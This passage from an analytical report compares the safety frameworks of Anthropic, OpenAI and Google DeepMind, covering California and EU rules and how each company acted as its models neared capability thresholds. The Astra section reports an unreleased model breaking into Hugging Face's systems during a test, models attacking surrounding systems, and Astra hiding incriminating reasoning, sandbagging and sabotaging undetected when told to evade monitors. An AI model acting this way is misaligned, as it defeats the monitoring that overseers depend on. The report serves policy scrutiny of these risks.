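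Thresholds therefore seem to be the main cause of Anthropic's larger changes, since both the company's own account and the timing of the changes support that explanation. Politics and competition help explain why Anthropic responded by promising less. Routine review is the best available explanation for the timing of Google DeepMind's revisions. For OpenAI's 2025 revision, the evidence does not favour any one of the five explanations. OpenAI's next version should be a better test, because the company has already said that its models have outgrown the old text. OpenAI's account will gain support if the new framework turns the stricter practices of August 2026 into firm rules, while the critics' explanation will look stronger if it relaxes the duties that apply at Critical.

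## Whether new laws made the frameworks more alike

All three companies must now meet the same two sets of rules, one from California and one from the European Union. If laws make the frameworks more alike, the similarities should appear first in the documents the companies wrote for regulators, and then perhaps in their voluntary rules.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework, and comply with it, describing how the company approaches ten subjects:

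- national, international and industry standards;
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- safeguards;
- reviews of those safeguards before release or extensive internal use;
- the use of outside assessors;
- updates to the framework;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- critical safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- risks from the company's own use of its models.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, and OpenAI and Google signed it. The Code requires more detail than SB 53. A company must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards for each. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have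 reached so far.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The framework, with any redactions explained | An unredacted copy for the EU's AI Office; a public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if the framework or the company's adherence to it may be materially undermined |
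| Changes | New text and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification" | A changelog saying how and why, with every update; a copy to the AI Office within five business days of internal approval |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | None in the Code; the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows the Californian model and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027, so it can have little effect on frameworks published before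 then.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. An analysis by the California State Assembly says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company with very high thresholds and weak safeguards could comply, as long as it described them accurately and followed its own framework.

The Code goes further, at least on paper. A company that signs it may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This rule covers training and applies even if rivals are careless, so it is broader than any duty to stop in Anthropic's current RSP. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and could presumably take rivals' models into account when doing so.

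### Two separate documents and one shared one

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

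OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect. OpenAI says the document is its framework under that law, but only the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI gives the full EU framework to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot check whether it is stricter than the summary.

Google DeepMind probably uses the FSF for both purposes, though the FSF does not say so. Zhu collected companion documents from Anthropic and OpenAI but lists none from Google DeepMind. The FSF's wording also suggests a link to the Code. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind considers the chance of its safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", and the Code uses the same three words in the same order for the same subject. The FSF's rule for an early review closely follows the Code's, and its new governance section uses the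 Code's phrase "across all levels of the organization" to describe how responsibilities are allocated.

The list of changes in version 3.1 matches the laws' requirements less closely. It gives a purpose for only one of its six items, the higher security level, while the Code requires reasons and SB 53 requires a justification. The company may have given regulators a fuller account.

### How far the likeness goes

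The documents written for regulators cover much the same risks. The Code singles out four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The table splits the first into two rows because the companies treat nuclear and radiological weapons differently.

| Risk | RSP 3.4 | Anthropic's compliance framework | PF 2 | OpenAI's governance framework | FSF 3.1 |
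|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds | Tiers | Thresholds | Tiers | TCL and CCL |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Covered | Research only | Covered, but absent from the upper tiers | TCL and CCL |
| Cyberattacks | None | Tiers | Thresholds | Tiers | CCL |
| Harmful manipulation | None | "Nascent" tiers | None | Covered, without tiers | Exploratory CCL |
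| Loss of control | Reporting category | Tiers | Research only | Tiers, mostly exploratory | TCL |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary rules have different gaps, but their legal documents cover all four of the Code's risks. The law seems to have caused at least part of this shared coverage. For example, Anthropic's first announcement of its compliance framework did not mention manipulation, and the company added tiers for it in March 2026.

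The two companies' legal documents also have similar rules on revision. In both, the company promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, which combines California's deadline with the EU's changelog. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such deadline.

But the thresholds come from each company's voluntary rules. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the PF's High threshold almost word for word, and its third tier repeats the Critical threshold. Anthropic revised its RSP threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026 and the matching one in its compliance framework 13 days later. In July it changed the RSP's threshold for automated AI research, then revised the compliance framework 16 days later "to align with updates" to the RSP.

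Because of the law, the companies now address the same list of subjects and follow some of the same procedures, but they still don't share a view of when a model becomes dangerous. The law has had little visible effect on Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary rules. Google DeepMind, which seems to have only one document, has put the legal language directly into its main framework.

### METR's list of common elements

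The three companies' frameworks contained all nine common elements on METR's list, which might seem to show that the new laws had a stronger effect. In the December 2025 version, METR also quoted matching passages from SB 53 and the Code, for example on capability thresholds.

However, METR had already described these common features in August 2024, when its report covered only three policies. That was eleven months before the EU published the Code and thirteen months before California's governor signed SB 53. The influence ran mostly from the companies to the lawmakers. California's legislature wrote in the law that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as a best practice.

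The list is also too coarse to measure how alike the frameworks are. METR records only whether a framework contains an element, so a framework that requires the company to halt counts the same as one that says the company may halt. METR notes that some policies differ substantially.

The December list is also out of date on halting. It lists all three companies as having conditions for stopping development, but two months later Anthropic made its remaining conditions depend on rivals, and by April Google DeepMind had removed its sentence about a hold. The companies became less alike on this element after SB 53 took effect.

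Similar wording may spread further through templates. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which any company may copy freely, draws mainly on the Code. If several companies use this template, their documents could look more alike without any change in their safeguards.

### Did the law set a floor?

The law may have set a minimum standard for promises that the companies had been loosening. Anthropic made this argument when it published its compliance framework, saying SB 53 ensures that "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models become more capable or competition grows.

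Anthropic was referring to transparency practices, and it is largely right about those. A large developer can no longer withdraw its framework altogether or ignore the one it has published. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue, so the publicity might hurt the company more than the fine.

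California's law is also stricter than the companies' own rules about information that is already public. A company may leave out risks from information the public can get elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. The law therefore still covers a risk even if a rival has carelessly released a model that poses it, though a company may consider that release when deciding which safeguards are enough.

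The legal minimum applies only to the documents the companies have named as their legal frameworks, and some of the strongest promises are elsewhere. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework but not in its governance framework, the legal document, which has only a general rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk. If OpenAI ignored the halt, the attorney general would have a harder case than if the promise were in the governance framework.

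SB 53 still applies to the voluntary rules in a limited way. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A lawyer might also argue that the PF and the RSP fit the law's broad definition of a framework. But a company that openly changes a voluntary promise is not making a false statement. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its duty to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

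A legal minimum can even lead companies to weaken stricter promises. SB 53 requires a yearly review, with updates "as appropriate". Google DeepMind moved closer to that minimum when it replaced its promise of a yearly update with one of a yearly review, though it has not said that the law was the reason. According to Zhu, Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve months, a change it says will "align with regulatory obligations".

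### Did promises move into thinner documents?

The other reading is that separate legal documents let companies replace detailed promises in their main frameworks with general ones. Anthropic's commitments on security audits are the best test, because Zhu classifies them as moved from the RSP to the compliance framework. The table compares RSP 2.2 with the July 2026 version of the compliance framework.

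| Subject | RSP 2.2 | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Independent validation of threat models and risk assessments | "Third party risk assessments" |
| Security controls | An audit of a sample, to see whether they work | Regular testing and independent review |
| Simulated attacks | Periodic, broad, independent tests by renowned experts | Penetration testing, with no stated standard for the testers |
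| Follow-up | Share findings and progress on repairs with management | Use the insights to strengthen security |
| Strength of the wording | "Develop plans" and "we expect" | A plain statement of what the company does |
| Penalty for failing to comply | None in the policy | Up to $1 million under SB 53 |

The new text is less detailed. Under the old text, an auditor could have checked whether Anthropic had tested a sample of its controls and whether the attackers were recognized experts. "Regularly" in the new text could mean every month or every two years. But the old text was less binding than its detail suggests, because Anthropic promised only to develop plans and said what it expected them to include. The new text describes what Anthropic does, and the company now risks a penalty if that description is false.

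The changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework lists no change to the security section since December 2025. If the changelog is complete, the general wording already existed while RSP 2.2 was in force, and in February Anthropic deleted the more detailed of two overlapping passages rather than writing new wording to replace it. Outsiders cannot easily check this without the withdrawn earlier versions.

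The law doesn't explain why Anthropic's new text is so vague. OpenAI faces the same rules, and it names two recognized outside checks in its governance framework: a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an independent auditor examines whether security controls worked over a period of time, and certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard. Anthropic could have kept similar detail.

Regulators may still receive some of the detail that readers of the RSP have lost. Under the Code, a company must send the AI Office a report on each model and include any available reports from independent security reviews. Officials could therefore learn more about Anthropic's audits than the RSP ever told the public.

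Such moves are also rare. Zhu found 306 changes to existing commitments at seven companies, and only eight were relocations, including promises that became recommendations within the same framework. Most of the promises that the companies weakened, such as Anthropic's promise to delete model weights, did not move to a legal document. Thinner compliance documents can therefore explain only a small part of the loosening, and the laws' minimum requirements were too weak to prevent the rest.

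## Whether the rules held when models reached the thresholds

By December 2026, at least one model at each of the three companies had come close to a threshold in its framework. Each company could follow the rule in force, change it first or do more than it required, and they sometimes combined these responses.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give dangerous help to someone making a weapon.

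This followed the policy, which had placed the burden of proof on the company since RSP 2.0. The safeguards were also in place when customers first got the model.

But eight days earlier, Anthropic had widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. It made the change in version 2.2, which it describes as "a minor revision".

In October 2024 the company had made non-binding plans to set up an insider threat programme, encourage staff to report risks and run mock attacks that included insiders. The amendment still allowed all of this, but the measures no longer had to be good enough to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model.

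If Anthropic's security had fallen short of the old standard, the company could have kept the model in use only with interim measures that gave the same assurance. The amendment may therefore have prevented a delay, or it may have made no difference because the security already met that standard. Anthropic hasn't publicly settled this, because it explained that such insiders pose little risk but not whether it could have stopped them.

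Anthropic followed its rule on protection against misuse but changed its rule on security before having to comply with it. Its handling of misuse is still the best example from the three companies of a framework working as planned, because Anthropic named a danger in advance, prepared for it and acted before the danger was certain.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

Nine months later, Anthropic responded differently to a similar doubt about the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. At that threshold, RSP 2.2 required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models.

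In May 2025, when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it acted as if the model had. On 10 February 2026, it was also unsure about Claude Opus 4.6, but it kept to its judgment that the model had not crossed the threshold in question.

Anthropic still responded to the doubt by publishing, on the same day, the external version of its promised sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. Such a report covers much of the same ground as an affirmative case, so Anthropic did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

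The two documents still carried different obligations. If Anthropic had accepted that the model had crossed the threshold, it would have had to show that it had dealt with the risks. Because it hadn't accepted this, it could publish a report with an uncomfortable finding and carry on. Two weeks later, RSP 3.0 removed that threshold and the duty attached to it.

Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and had written the report, so the cost of extra safeguards does not fully explain its choice. It may have sincerely believed that the model was below the threshold. But it changed the rule before it had to find out whether it could make the affirmative case.

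### Astra from August to November 2026

OpenAI's case is the best documented of the three because the company published several accounts of it while it was still going on.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Another unreleased OpenAI model breaks into Hugging Face's systems during a test |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training and says it will revise the PF |
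| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had put on hold |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra meets the Critical threshold and calls its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |
| 17 November | It publishes safety results for two newer models, still using the 2025 thresholds |

OpenAI made the first announcement within a day of reaching its conclusion, which it based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for major deployments, so it did not have to disclose a doubt about an unreleased model.

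OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused only the internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, an Axios article (2026), described the slowdown as required by the PF.

By 18 August, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said that a "significant number" of Astra workloads also remained paused and that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development because of safety concerns.

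It is unclear how much of the slowdown the PF caused. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, it wrote that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and allowed it to harden its training systems. The pause on Astra work that fell below the new security standard is more clearly connected to the PF, because OpenAI announced it together with the finding on Critical capability.

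### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

Whether OpenAI obeyed the PF's instruction to halt development at Critical, until it had specified suitable safeguards, depends on when the instruction took effect.

If the requirement to halt applies only once OpenAI has determined that a model is Critical, it took effect around 1 September. OpenAI had specified its safeguards by then, so it did not have to halt. On this reading, the pauses in August went beyond what the text required. OpenAI promises only to "start to work on safeguards" for a model that appears likely to cross a threshold.

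If the instruction took effect on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the capability, the company only partly complied. It listed new controls that day, but eleven days later it was still defining and introducing requirements while some training and testing of Astra continued. On a strict reading, development should have stopped completely until the requirements were finished.

The first reading fits the text better. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but it uses the word "halt" for models that actually have the capability. Even so, the rule has a weakness, because a company can avoid a full stop by completing its safeguards before it confirms what the model can do. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this problem by placing the burden of doubt on the company.

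Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, and that its framework committed the company to pause at that point. OpenAI had said only that the model "may" meet the threshold. The difference affects whether the framework already required a pause.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it did not. The statement was an expectation rather than a promise, but it concerned the most dangerous models the framework covers. When OpenAI released Astra, outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare the new safeguards against.

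Some of OpenAI's new practices are more exact than anything in the PF. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule pauses a single activity, not a model's development, but a reviewer could check whether staff had followed it. Because the rule is outside the PF, OpenAI could drop it without publishing a new version of the framework.

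### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and declared the safeguards adequate in the same post. The evidence that Astra had reached the threshold was strong. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The evidence for the second claim is harder to judge. OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and the model taking harmful actions on its own. It limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. In tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

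That is a reduction of almost four-fifths, and OpenAI has other protections that may catch the remaining requests. But the PF does not specify what rate is low enough, so OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion, in the same words, with a refusal rate of 80 or 99 percent. AI Lab Watch had criticized this omission in 2025.

OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

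OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model with High or Critical capabilities can undermine its safeguards, the "potential response" is to require a case for the safeguards that holds up despite that ability. OpenAI also warns that a model able to bypass monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

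OpenAI answered that the evasion appeared mainly when testers asked for it, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. This makes it reasonable to think that Astra was unlikely to evade its monitors, but does not show that they would catch it if it tried. OpenAI was therefore relying on the model to behave well, although its framework suggests a safeguard at this point that would work even if the model did not. The framework lists this safeguard only as a potential response, so releasing Astra did not clearly break a rule.

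OpenAI also used outside testers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of the model's alignment by the British government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

### The framework that OpenAI promised to revise

OpenAI had not published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. On 18 August it wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to unify its safeguards across training and release, and to reflect what future models can do and where they operate. Axios and other outlets reported this as a rewrite, and Axios added that most of the document dated from 2023. However, the threshold and the halt instruction that applied to Astra came from the 2025 version.

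In a later post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

If OpenAI made this a firm rule in the PF, the rule would cover much more than the current halt instruction. The company would need to make a written case for each frontier run, including runs for models that have not reached Critical. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and describes its guidelines as early. It could also keep the rule in a separate document and leave the PF unchanged.

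OpenAI still applies the 2025 version of its framework. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups results by the three Tracked Categories. The company determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and is the first publicly released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for admitting the second result "rather than dodging". OpenAI increased its monitoring and alignment checks as well as the security that the PF requires at that threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that these steps would be enough when it mattered most. He also notes that in some tests the new model evades monitoring better than the first Astra did, so the problem OpenAI reported in September had grown by November.

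### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the early warning

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold that Google DeepMind had set below its CCL for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. Google wrote in its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models that the model had not reached the CCL, but that a later version might do so within months. Google said it had sped up its work on safeguards and was putting a response plan in place.

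This is what FSF 2.0 required. Google DeepMind had promised to prepare a response plan if a model triggered an early warning, and it could keep offering the model because it needed an approved safety case only once the model reached the CCL. Nothing in the company's account suggests that it did much more than the framework required.

That September, Google published FSF 3.0, with the less precise cyberattack thresholds that Stelling and colleagues criticized. No evidence links the change to Google's warning that the threshold might be months away, but the new wording made it harder for outsiders to tell whether a later Gemini model had crossed it.

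Google also faced an easier test than Anthropic and OpenAI did, because an early warning required the company only to make a plan, not to delay a release or stop any training.

### What the written rules contributed

The rules had the most effect when they gave a company something definite to prepare for. Anthropic knew for more than a year which safeguards it would need at ASL-3. OpenAI could compare Astra with its definition of Critical cyber capability, and it published its doubt about whether the model met that definition. Without the definition, OpenAI could have described the model as a major advance for cyberdefence, and outsiders would have found it harder to ask why work had not slowed down.

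In June 2025, OpenAI described the steps it was taking as its models approached the High capability threshold in biology, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI presents its response to Astra as a continuation of the same approach. A company can get into the habit of following its written framework this way, even if the wording leaves it a lot of freedom.

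The rules had less influence on how much protection the companies considered enough. They required both companies to address the question but did not determine the answer. Anthropic lowered its standard for security against insiders shortly before having to meet it, and OpenAI decided for itself when the remaining risk from Astra was small enough.

None of these cases tested whether a company would follow its rules when doing so required a major sacrifice. Anthropic had its safeguards ready at launch, OpenAI finished its own within weeks, and Google had only received a warning. Critics worry about what a company will do if a model crosses a threshold and adequate safeguards are a year or more away. Anthropic foresaw that situation at its higher safety levels and, before any model reached them, removed the requirement to pause.

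It is also impossible to know what the companies would have done without written rules. OpenAI had a strong reason to improve its security after the Hugging Face break-in, whatever its framework required. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. He cited a general principle rather than a particular rule, which suggests that the company might have slowed down even without written rules.

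### What outsiders could not see

Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI said it considered Astra's safeguards sufficient, but not whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended the release without reservations or whether anyone had overruled the group. The PF gives OpenAI's employees, but not the public, the right to ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation.

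Reports about Astra's alignment also differed. In August, Axios took Altman's remark as a signal that the model was showing signs of misalignment. On 1 September, OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date". These reports could both be true, because OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training in the meantime and Astra's predecessors also had problems. Outsiders could not check this because they could not compare the versions of the model.

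The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, a few weeks before the decision on Astra. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Readers cannot tell from the framework how many people test the models, or whether those people have enough time and authority.

The information missing from Anthropic is how its security compared with the old insider standard, and what its staff knew about Opus 4.6 that the outside version of the sabotage report left out. For Google DeepMind, it is mainly the response plan for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which FSF 2.0 did not require the company to publish. Google DeepMind now directs readers to safety reports, including one for Gemini 3 Pro, for its full evaluation results and mitigation plans.

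Employees can see more, and both Anthropic and OpenAI give them ways to report a possible breach. Anthropic expanded its channels in February 2026 and let staff make informal inquiries about possible violations of the RSP. OpenAI promises to investigate reports and correct any violation it confirms. These channels help only if a rule is clear enough for someone to recognize a violation. For example, an employee who thought Astra's safeguards were too weak would have had no number in the PF to cite.
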